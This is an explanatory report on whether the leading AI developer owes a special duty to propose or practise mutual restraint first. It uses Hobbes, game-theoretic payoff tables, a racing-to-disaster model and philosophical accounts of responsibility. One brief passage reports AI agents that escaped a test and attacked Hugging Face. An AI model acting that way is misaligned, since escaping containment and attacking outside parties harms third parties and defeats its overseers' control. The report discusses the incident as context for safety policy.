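# Whether the leading AI developer has a special duty to propose restraint first

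## What a lead is, and what a leader could do with it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Only a handful exist, and they compete for customers, staff and money. During 2026, senior people at several of them concluded that the field as a whole was moving too fast. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), then chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that no laboratory has solved the control and monitoring of its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Few of these people think their own company can safely slow down alone. In *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) described executives and researchers who were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everybody at once.

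Restraint means slowing, delaying or limiting the development or use of more capable models for safety. If each developer would accept restraint on condition that the others did, someone still has to propose it, and the leading company is an obvious candidate. Rivals and governments watch it, it may be able to accept some delay, and its pace arguably drives everyone else's. But there is a serious argument that a careful company does more good by staying ahead and leading the rest of the industry to adopt better habits.

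### The companies

Five American companies are the core of the group at the end of 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that all five signed a safety pact at the White House in September. Nvidia signed too, though it was included mainly because it supplies the chips the others use to train their models.

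Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, trail the American ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. No rule settles whether six to twelve months counts as "near" the frontier, but the gap is small enough that American officials cite it as an argument against any slowdown. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not.

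### Measuring a lead in months

The leader is the frontier developer whose best model, released or not, is ahead of every rival's. Its lead is the time the nearest rival would need to match what the leader can do now. If the leader reaches some level of capability in January and the closest competitor would get there in May, the lead is four months. Months are a better unit than test scores here because the leader's choice is about how long it could wait and what it would do in that time.

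The words "released or not" matter because a company's most powerful model may not be public. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Five days later it revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Curi, Mills and Fried noted. A ranking of the companies by their public products that week would have left out the stronger model. Public rankings generally have this defect because outside testers mostly test models they can access. This is one reason people dispute who leads at present.

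Revenue is an even worse guide to who is ahead. In the three months to June 2026, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion and Anthropic more than $11.5 billion, according to Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Investors complained that OpenAI was falling behind. That summer, OpenAI was finding signs that Astra, then unreleased, might cross the company's own threshold for critical cyberattack capability. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was ahead in capability, but a company can clearly trail a rival by billions of dollars in revenue while holding a model at the frontier.

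Chips are a means to a lead, so having the most chips is different from leading. A developer with more chips can pull ahead or catch up faster, and it can also use them to serve customers, which doesn't advance the frontier. The clearest example is Nvidia, which dominates the supply of AI chips but is not considered the leader in models.

Theft can also erase a lead of months. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a rival who stole the leader's weights could match its model almost immediately. Tighter security therefore also protects the time the leader might later want to use.

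### What the companies did in 2026

Six events supply most of the facts in the argument.

- February: Anthropic dropped from its safety policy the commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics whom the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, brought together in November cited the decision against the company.
- July: employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. By 19 September 1,386 employees had signed, Amodei and Pachocki among them.
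- 18 August: with OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company announced that it had slowed its training. It had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks, Liu reported, and had since restarted some of the work, but its largest planned run was still on hold.
- September: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in three steps. Anthropic committed itself to the first, which was to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The second was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.
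- 29 September: the chiefs or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories committed themselves to internal controls, a separate internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and created no legal requirements.
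- 30 November: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI and listed steps Anthropic had taken alone. It had put off pretraining its next model (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using any frontier-advancing model for research on further capabilities, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported.

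### Four acts, from cheap to dear

People who say that the leader should "do something" often conflate four quite different things, which vary mainly in what the leader gives up.

Proposing restraint requires the least sacrifice. The leader offers its rivals, publicly or privately, an agreement under which all of them would restrain themselves, and no training run has to stop while the rivals consider it. The main risk is probably legal, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break competition law. Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

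A proposal has terms that a rival can accept or refuse, and much of the public talk in 2026 had none. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writing in August that the entire field would "have to coordinate on shared safety standards", which is a prediction or perhaps a wish. Something closer to terms was circulating by the autumn, when Altman took his employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The Accord has made proposing easier still, since its signatories could now make offers at their regular meetings. The Accord itself is a pact among rivals about controls and audits, and no signatory agreed in it to slow down.

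Next, the developer could press a government for a law that binds everyone, which removes the need for rivals to consent. The five principles Amodei put forward in November cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, and pacing of the frontier. He also wants a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas and to leave companies liable for the harm they do. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses his passages on these two points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

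Pressing for a law exposes the leader to political attack. Amodei says his company's advocacy has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and an attempt to capture its regulators, and Basu describes him as a bogeyman of the Trump movement. But the leader loses little if the law fails, and if it passes, it also binds every rival within its reach. A developer can therefore easily pretend to support a law. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, remarked in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. So a developer's lobbying is better evidence than its essays that it is really pressing for a law. A national law does not bind foreign developers, which is why Amodei's plan has a third step.

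Going first means practising restraint before rivals have agreed to it or begun their own. OpenAI did this in August. Altman said the company would "act unilaterally in the meantime", and Anthropic saw no need to pause, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI alone therefore lost weeks to the pause, and it estimated that its new monitoring would also use computing power equal to about a fifth of whatever it monitored. Outsiders can't easily tell how much it gave up. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Liu also relays a suspicion among online commentators that a company could pass off a disappointing training run as a safety pause. On 23 October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the stronger containment it had built and ends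 with the resumption of frontier training.

Some unilateral safety measures fall outside this category. When Anthropic admits outside evaluators, it gives up privacy, and the evaluators may later make an agreement easier to check, but admitting them doesn't slow development. The 14-day wait does count, as a small case. A developer need not be the leader to go first, since a company in third place can also stop a training run.

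Only the leader can "spend the lead", which means using up some or all of it on caution instead of on further capability. A developer that is four months ahead and stops training for three has one month left, provided its rival keeps to its old pace. Whether a delay uses up the lead depends on what the developer delays. If it keeps a finished model from customers while its own researchers use it to build the next one, it loses revenue, perhaps a great deal, but its capability lead may not shrink at all. Delaying pretraining does use up the lead, because the next model arrives later.

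Using up the whole lead, the greatest sacrifice of the four acts, means holding back until the nearest rival has almost caught up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends something similar for a whole country. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The lead here is America's over China, which is longer than any one company's lead over its closest rivals. Lifland still considers it far too short, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

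These acts are ordered only roughly from least to most expensive. Going first for two weeks, for example, could cost a developer less than a long campaign in Congress. But only the first two acts leave the developer free to continue at full speed until others agree or a legislature votes.

### When a duty is special

This report assumes that every frontier developer, whatever its rank, has some duty to seek mutual restraint. Amodei comes close to this view in his September essay, where he wrote that every frontier company ought to behave as if a July incident had been its own. In that incident, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

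A special duty is one that a party has because of its position, on top of the duties everybody shares. Here the position is being ahead, so some good reasons for a company to hold back are not part of this duty. OpenAI slowed down in August after its own models had attacked someone, but it would have had the same duty to be cautious in fifth place. Similarly, a company that has promised its staff or the public to put safety first is bound by that promise whether or not it is ahead.

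The leader's duty might be special because it is more demanding. Every developer would then owe the same kind of effort, but the leader would have to act despite losses that would excuse a follower. If all developers must propose restraint and press for a law, the leader might also have to go first, and losing a few weeks would not justify refusing.

The leader might instead have the same duty as the other developers but have to act on it first, without waiting to see who else speaks. This is a much lighter burden, since once the leader has made a fair offer, it has done its part and the followers must answer.

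Alternatively, the leader's duty might differ in kind from other companies' duties. Only the leader can choose to give up some of its lead, or say with authority how far the frontier has advanced. Followers would have corresponding duties, such as not using the leader's pause to overtake it. On this reading, it makes little sense to ask who owes more, because the companies owe different things.

An argument for a duty in one of these three senses may not support the other two. Someone could hold that the leader must speak first but need not give up even a month of its lead. Someone else could think the leader should use up its lead quietly and leave the diplomacy to governments.

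The question is whether a frontier developer, simply because it is ahead of all its rivals, owes more toward mutual restraint than they do, owes it sooner, or owes something they cannot give.

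## Offering restraint and practising it first

A developer can propose restraint without losing training time, but it can fall behind its rivals if it practises restraint first. Even a strict duty to propose restraint therefore doesn't by itself imply a duty to go first. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made this point in *Leviathan* in 1651, and economists now make much the same point with payoff tables.

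### Hobbes on performing first

Hobbes starts from people who live without any government. Each has a right to whatever he thinks will keep him alive, including other people's bodies, so nobody is safe. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, he derives two rules from this. The first is to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it. The second is to be willing, when others are too, to give up the right to all things and keep only as much liberty as one would allow them. If the others will not give up their right, nobody has a reason to give up his own, because he would "expose himself to prey, which no man is bound to".

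Even when both sides are willing, timing remains a problem. Suppose two people agree that one will act now and the other later. Hobbes holds that without a common power to enforce the bargain, any reasonable suspicion makes it void. Whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after", because words are too weak to restrain ambition and avarice. Under a government, he argues, fear of punishment removes the suspicion, so whoever is due to go first must do so.

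Chapter 15, Hobbes's *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, adds a distinction between conscience and conduct. The laws of nature always oblige people to want them to take effect, but oblige them to act only where there is security. A man who kept every promise in a place where nobody else did would "make himselfe a prey to others". His endeavour to follow the laws must still be "unfeigned and constant". Wishing privately for a slowdown hardly seems enough to meet that standard. A frontier developer would probably have to make its rivals a real offer, at least. Hobbes also holds that a man who has enough security that others will keep the rules, but breaks them himself, is seeking war.

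Hobbes's account also suggests that a pause is worth more after an offer than before one. He imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answers that once one party has performed, the other has reason to perform too, because nobody survives without allies and people ally with a known cheat only by mistake. This answer applies only to agreements. Someone who gives up a right without an agreement, hoping for friendship or a good name, has made a gift. The recipient owes gratitude, which means trying to give the giver no reasonable cause to regret it. A developer that halts without an agreement is in the giver's position, and its rivals owe it less than they would owe a partner in an agreement.

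Hobbes excuses people from practising restraint first only when it would bring them "certain ruine", and a company that stops training for two weeks is far from ruin. American developers also live under a government that could enforce a pact among them, although it has not done so and competition law is an obstacle. No such power governs both American and Chinese developers, so the excuse is much stronger between them.

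He also treats the parties as equals, so his account has little place for a leader, but his warning about the terms of peace applies to one. He holds that people who think themselves equal will accept peace only on equal terms, and that nobody making peace may reserve a right he would deny to the rest. If the leader proposed that all developers freeze at their present levels, it would be reserving first place for itself, and a follower could fairly object.

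### Two payoff tables

Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or continue. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff, then B's. A higher number is better for that company, all things considered, including the danger. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

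A gains one point by continuing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 that joint restraint gives them.

The second table is an assurance problem, in which each party would restrain itself if it were sure the other would, but not otherwise. The only change is that a company that continues alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because it sees little value in winning with a model it can't control.

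| Assurance problem | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. A does better to restrain if B restrains and to continue if B continues. Restraining has the higher average payoff once A puts the chance that B will restrain above one half. If A puts that chance at 40 per cent, restraining is worth 1.2 on average and continuing 1.4. At 60 per cent, the figures are 1.8 and 1.6.

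An offer with no penalty for cheating achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by cheating even after both have signed. If a company were penalised two points for continuing to train while its partner had stopped, its payoff would fall from 4 to 2, and the prisoner's dilemma would become the assurance problem. In practice, such a penalty means a contract with inspections, or a law.

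In the assurance problem, words can be enough. A only has to raise B's confidence that A will restrain past one half, and this in turn raises A's confidence in B past one half. But B still has to judge whether A's offer is sincere, because a company that secretly means to continue also has a motive to talk its rival into stopping. It gets 2 if the rival restrains and only 1 if the rival continues.

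Going first gives very different results in the two tables. Suppose A stops for good, and B sees this before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, B carries on and gets 4, while A gets nothing. In the assurance problem, B stops too, because that gives it 3 instead of 2, and both get the outcome they wanted. If A doesn't know which kind of rival it faces, stopping first is better for A than both carrying on only if A thinks the chance that B is the cooperative kind is above one third. Evidence, including experiments on leading by example, is needed to judge whether real rivals follow.

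A refused offer leaves A with 1 in either table, the same as if it had made no offer, but restraint that nobody follows leaves it with 0. Someone who thinks the leader must practise restraint first therefore has to justify that loss or show that it is unlikely, and the case for making an offer does neither.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said in Davos

On 20 January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, shared a stage with Dario Amodei at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the change right, and that this would take some coordination. Amodei expected human-level AI sooner than Hassabis did, but said he preferred Hassabis's timeline.

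The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei that he could just slow down. He replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement with them. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out".

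Near the end, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should perhaps hope for the technology to take longer, and one of the two men answered, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The World Economic Forum's transcript, which was made with speech-recognition software and carries a warning that it may contain errors, attributes the line to Hassabis. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* (2026) attribute it to Amodei. The difference matters little, as both men had already said something similar. Transformer also reported that Hassabis went further on another panel, answering "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in.

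Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, since each would prefer to slow down but none would do it alone. That description fits both tables, because in each a company would rather see everyone hold back than everyone continue, but would be foolish to hold back alone. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could therefore truthfully say everything that Hassabis said. Nobody in Davos asked him the question that would distinguish the two cases, which is what he would do if he had seen his rivals stop and nobody would punish him for carrying on.

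The exchange still fits the assurance table better, at least between the two men. Amodei's confidence that they could work it out makes little sense if each expects the other to cheat. His view of China is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because he wanted an enforceable agreement there. The two games can also combine. If A has assurance payoffs and B has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, B continues whatever A does, and A, knowing this, continues too. One rival like B is therefore enough to keep a company from slowing down, even if it sincerely wants to.

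Neither man made an offer in Davos. Hassabis came closer in July, when he proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported. Hassabis thus identified what would trigger restraint, but not who would stop first or for how long.

### Two firms racing towards a disaster

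In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh begin with the Davos exchange and ask why coordination is so hard if both sides want it. Their model has two identical firms. Each firm's technology improves at a constant speed until the firm stops, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's earnings rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does.

Both firms also face a hazard, a chance per unit of time that a disaster will permanently wipe out their profits. It depends only on how advanced the frontier firm is, and it never falls as the frontier advances. The hazard comes from developing the technology, so once both firms stop, it disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

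A firm that is level with its rival compares two rates, the percentage gain in profit from pulling slightly ahead and the hazard. While the gain is larger, the firm would like to continue even if its rival stopped immediately. The ceiling of the race is the point at which the hazard equals the gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, no equilibrium takes the frontier past this ceiling.

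The proof works backwards. Suppose that one firm has stopped at the ceiling. The other could now pull ahead, but at this point the extra profit is no longer worth the extra danger, so it stops too. Knowing this, a firm can stop first without falling behind, because its rival will see the stop and match it immediately, so it has no reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms.

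One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how high the ceiling can be. Each firm earns a share of a prize that grows by 30 per cent per period with its own technology, and the firm with the better technology takes the larger share. In the version worked out here, a firm that pulls slightly ahead of a level rival gains a further 50 per cent per period in market share, for a total of 80 per cent. The hazard of a disaster starts at 20 per cent per period and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. It reaches 80 per cent after about 3.5 periods, which is the ceiling. But the gain in market share comes entirely at the rival's expense, so two firms that could bind each other to stop on the same day would count only the 30 per cent and stop after about one period. The chance of a disaster by then is about 22 per cent, compared with 78 per cent at the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh chose these numbers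 for illustration, not to estimate the danger from AI.

Both payoff tables apply in this race, at different stages. Between 1 and 3.5 periods the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would gain from a joint stop but each would keep going if the other stopped. Past the ceiling they face the assurance problem, since each wants to stop if the other does. Perfect visibility and trust solve only the assurance problem, so an unenforced offer made early in the race would fail even between two honest, rational firms.

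#### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses profits as its rival's technology improves, and it continues to face the risk of disaster because the frontier is still advancing. If firms learn of each other's stops slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are also equilibria in which both stop.

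Faster news that a rival has halted removes the endless race, but then each firm would like to stop second. The second firm to stop leads during the delay and halts only when it knows that the other has halted. Past the ceiling, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to give in. Faster news reduces the gain from waiting, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

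The values below come from their formulas, assuming a constant hazard of 1 per period and an average delay of two periods. Each is the worth of a firm's future as a multiple of its current profit per period.

| Course of events | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop at once | 10.0 |
| The rival stops first, and the firm stops when it finds out | 5.5 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.2 |
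| Both firms race for ever | 1.2 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival never stops | 0.7 |

Stopping first is far better than racing for ever, provided the rival follows. Stopping second is better still, and a joint stop beats everything.

#### How much trust it takes

The last part of the paper adds the possibility that either firm is a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust is the probability that the other firm is rational, and it divides the possibilities into three zones.

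With low trust, the firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. In the middle zone, rational firms may all stop at once or never stop. No firm will stop first on its own, but each will stop on a common date if it expects the other to do the same. With high trust, going first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely to hold out, which limits the chance that two rational firms race for ever. That chance is at most one in four when the odds are twice those at the edge of the high-trust zone.

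With the numbers in the table, the middle zone runs from about 9 to about 17 per cent. These thresholds are low because the assumed hazard is so high, at 1 per period. If it is 0.6 instead, the same formulas leave no middle zone, and the firms race to ruin unless each puts the chance that the other is rational above about 38 per cent. People who think the danger is smaller will therefore need more trust in a rival before they stop, and much of the disagreement over pauses may be about the size of the hazard.

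Better monitoring can also do harm. A firm that can quickly check whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation, so it is tempted not to stop on the common date. At odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, a joint stop is possible only while the average delay in confirming a stop exceeds about 2.3 periods. Going first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below roughly 0.6 periods. At delays between these two thresholds, the firms keep racing until disaster.

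None of this shows that the leader should move first. The firms start level and have the same payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh show that there is an equilibrium in which one designated firm stops first, but it could be either firm. The firm that waits does at least as well as the one that stops, so each would rather the other stopped first. A race with a real leader would differ in at least one way. If the leader stopped, the frontier would stand still until another firm caught up, but if a follower stopped, it would keep moving. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse that case, but they conjecture that if the second firm's technology also adds to the risk, a firm that stops first could embolden the others by making the race less dangerous for them.

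### What a conditional offer changes

A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a stated way if a stated condition holds, such as "We will stop on 1 March if you do, and stay stopped for as long as you do." This removes much of the disadvantage of moving first. If a rival openly refuses, the company loses nothing, because neither has stopped. If a rival accepts and then openly resumes, the company loses only the time until it resumes as well. The offer also gives firms in the middle zone of trust the common date they need. On Hobbes's account, a rival that accepts also enters an agreement and so owes performance, whereas it would owe only gratitude if the company had stopped first without one.

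Pausing first works only if a company can start again. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model it can't, but real pauses end, as OpenAI's did when it resumed frontier training in October. They note that when stops are reversible, the threat to resume could hold firms to a stop before the ceiling, which would help in the part of the race where talk alone doesn't work. The same threats could also sustain a race beyond the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh are still studying this case.

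The largest remaining risk is undetected cheating. A company that keeps its word while its rival trains in secret loses ground until it finds out, just as a company that stops first does. Inspections shorten that period, though Fudenberg and Koh's result on faster news is a reason to settle the date and the inspections together. Dividing the pause into short steps also limits the damage. If a company renews a one-week halt each week and can check on its rivals weekly, it risks losing little more than a week at a time.

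A company could also begin with something that doesn't slow it down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a company publish who inside it has the power to stop a system, and how long it takes to check a model compared with building one. A company could do this alone, and the step is designed to keep the disadvantage of going first small. It would give rivals some evidence about the company's character, which is what trust consists of in the model, but it would not show that anyone had stopped training.

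The condition also has to specify which companies must join. If it requires every frontier developer, a single refusal cancels the agreement, and the conditional commitments in companies' own safety policies can fail in the same way. If it names only the American companies, the signatories remain exposed to the Chinese ones. Hobbes would not accept this exposure as an excuse for breaking the agreement after signing it. In his view, only a fear arising from something new after the promise can justify breaking it.

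The offer also leaves open who should go first when the parties can't act at exactly the same moment. One of them has to halt a training run or admit an inspector slightly before the others, and the offer only reduces how long that party is exposed and how much it stands to lose. Anyone who wants the leader to go first needs a reason that applies only to the leader.

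## Leverage as a ground for the duty

One reason that might apply only to the leader is its leverage, meaning its ability to change what rivals or governments do. The argument has two premises:

1. Among the parties who ought to help bring about cooperation, whoever is best able to bring it about has the strongest duty to start.
2. The leader is best able to bring about restraint among frontier developers.

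The argument from leverage rests on a moral principle that ties duty to ability and a factual claim about the leader's leverage in the AI industry. If both are true, the leader has the strongest duty to go first, even if it has done nothing wrong and has no months to spare. The principle holds up fairly well for acts that require little sacrifice, such as making an offer. The factual claim is weaker, because most of the leader's means of influence are also available to someone else.

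A party is "best able" if its move would raise the chance of an agreement more than anyone else's would. Collins, in *Corporations' Duties in a Changing Climate*, illustrates this kind of reasoning with a supermarket that orders another thousand chickens each time it sells a thousand. A shopper who buys one chicken has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a thousand deaths, so on average the purchase causes one death. Proposals can be valued in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an offer from the leader would raise the chance of a joint pause from 5 to 15 per cent, and an offer from the second-placed company would raise it to 12. The leader's offer is worth a tenth of a pause, although nine times in ten it changes nothing, and the other company's is worth 7 per cent of one. The leader's offer is worth more, but both are worth making, and the gap between them is much smaller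 than the phrase "strongest duty" suggests.

### From ability to duty

The political philosopher David Miller asked in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) who should put right a bad situation when many people could. He calls a party "remedially responsible" if it has a special obligation to do so that others do not share equally. Being able to help can single a party out, as can having caused the harm, being to blame for it, or belonging to the same community as the victims. Miller gives none of these connections automatic priority and weighs whichever ones hold in a given case.

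Miller also notes that capacity includes both how effective a party would be and how much the effort would burden it. The strongest swimmer on a beach, for example, may be terrified of the sea. A leading developer might likewise be the most effective at starting talks but have the most to lose by halting a training run, so its capacity has to be judged separately for each act.

Because Miller lets several grounds for responsibility compete, capacity can sometimes outweigh blame. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that on such a theory, states that caused suffering and are to blame for it may escape having to remedy it. The same could happen among AI companies. A developer in third place whose models had attacked somebody could say that the leader was better able to organise a response. But the leader's duty to organise a response surely doesn't cancel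 the other company's duty to remedy the harm.

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young arrived at a similar list from a different problem, what shoppers and clothing companies owe to sweatshop workers. She thought the usual search for a culprit did not work there, because the harm came from many people following accepted rules. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, a critique, summarizes her model as holding that an agent shares responsibility for challenging an unjust process if and only if it takes part in that process, and that what the agent should do depends on its power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

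In frontier AI, only one of Young's four parameters, power over the process, supports assigning the duty to the leader in particular. Privilege belongs to those who gain from the process and could give up some of the gain without serious hardship, which includes all the large developers. Interest belongs partly to the people who stand to be harmed, because they have the most reason to want change. Collective ability means being able to draw on an existing organisation, and every signatory of September's White House Accord now has regular meetings to use. Young doesn't say how to weigh the parameters against each other.

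The same critic denies that taking part is either necessary or sufficient for responsibility. This dispute doesn't affect the comparison among frontier developers, because all of them take part in the race. It would matter if someone used Young's model to decide whether the US government or a chip supplier owes anything.

The political theorist Simon Caney comes closest to the principle that the leverage argument needs. In *Two Kinds of Climate Justice*, Caney (2014) separates the question of how to share the burden of addressing climate change fairly from the question of how to prevent the harm. Anyone who starts with the second question has to consider who can get others to act. Caney's Power/Responsibility Principle holds, roughly, that those who have the power to get others to do their part have a responsibility to use it.

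The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes the distinction that underlies this principle, a distinction that Caney took from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. A first-order responsibility is to cut emissions or help pay for the cuts. A second-order responsibility is to see that other people meet their first-order ones. In AI, restraining one's own development is first-order, and getting rivals to restrain theirs is second-order. Leverage is an ability to influence others, so it bears directly only on second-order responsibilities, and a company with no influence could still have a duty to slow down.

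In a later paper, *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (2016), Caney imagines two people who can both affect whether a university sells its fossil-fuel shares, one of them more than the other. He argues that, other things being equal, the more powerful person has the greater responsibility to act. Other things are often unequal, so he also considers whether each agent already has less than it is entitled to, since we cannot reasonably expect the same of Bangladesh as of Germany. No frontier developer is disadvantaged in that way. Caney also accepts the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith's view that all agents plausibly have a duty to signal their willingness to cooperate. On his view, every developer should say it is willing to cooperate, and the more influential ones should do more.

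Basing duties on ability faces two old objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the "ability to pay" principle complain that it separates the question of who pays from the question of who caused the problem, and that it assumes the well-off have a duty to give assistance, which some people reject. A weaker use of ability, which only excuses those who have little, avoids both objections. Zellentin, in *Climate change and international ethics*, notes that nearly all writers on climate justice give ability some weight, but that some may use it only in this weaker way. The leverage argument needs more than this, because it uses ability to create a duty.

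### A rescue that needs several people

*Collective Obligations and Collective Responsibility* (Gunnar Björnsson, 2019) describes a large group of children playing on air mattresses at a beach when the wind turns offshore. It is natural to say that the adults ought to save the children, even when no adult could do it alone. Suppose that a rescue takes a chain of four adults, and that five are present, none of them at fault. Four are strangers to each other, and the fifth is the local swimming teacher, whom the others would obey.

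If the teacher says nothing and the children drift away, most people would think worse of her than of the others, because she ought to have called out. This is some evidence that being able to help is enough to give someone a duty, even if she is not at fault, and that being listened to is a relevant ability. In *Mitigation Duties*, Bourban allows for this by listing the ability to influence other people's behaviour among the possible grounds of remedial responsibility.

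The teacher gives up almost nothing by calling out, which is probably why it is so easy to judge that she should. The others' obedience is no reason for her to take the deep end of the chain, and the tallest adult would be a better choice. Her influence gives her the job of organising the rescue, but it does not settle who should bear the danger.

The two jobs become the same if the strangers will not enter the water until they see her do it. She then organises them by wading in, and her influence gives her a reason to go first. For developers, the equivalent empirical question is whether rivals respond to an offer or only to an actual halt.

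If only three adults are on the beach, a human chain would fail and nobody has to form one. But the teacher may not know how many would join until she asks, so her doubts hardly excuse her from asking. Similarly, a leading developer that expects one rival to refuse has good reason to make its own halt conditional, but that doubt is a poor reason to make no offer.

If one of two swimming teachers were slightly better known, both would still have to call out. It would be absurd for the lesser-known teacher to stay silent because her colleague had a slightly stronger duty, though it would help if their instructions agreed.

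Fault would strengthen the duty. If the teacher had pushed the mattresses out herself, she would owe the children more than anyone else there, and her duty would include joining the rescue in the water. Bourban cites the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg for the view that a person has an additional reason to relieve suffering if she helped cause it. Collins treats capacity, benefit and culpable causation as separate sources of duty that add up, so a company with all three has a weightier duty than a company with one. Any extra causal responsibility the leader bears for the race would therefore be a separate ground, and the argument from leverage has to work without it.

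### Organising a group that could act

Collins (2019) argues in *The Tripartite Model*, a chapter of her book on group duties, that only collectives can have duties of their own. This gives a reason to distrust the common claim that "the industry" should slow down. She divides groups into three types. A collective, such as a state or a company, has a procedure for making decisions that can take moral considerations into account. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members share a goal and are disposed to work together on it. Any other collection of agents is a combination.

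On Collins's account, an individual company can have duties. Collins argues that a corporation must aim at some profit but not the most profit possible, so being a corporation does not prevent it from acting on moral reasons. Frontier developers as a group do not qualify, because they have agreed to hold meetings but have no common procedure for deciding on a halt. If Collins is right, the industry cannot have a duty to slow down, and the question is what each company owes.

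Collins answers that members of an unorganised group can have "coordination duties". Björnsson's commentary on the book, *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, describes these as duties to take steps that respond to the other members and aim at the group doing what is needed, or to express willingness to take such steps. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, Collins had already proposed a duty to take steps towards forming a collective, which then acquires the duty to act. For a developer, such steps might include drafting rules for a joint body that could verify a pause and decide when to end it. In *Beyond Individualism*, she extends the duty of signalling willingness to cover individuals who could do more good together than the total they could do separately.

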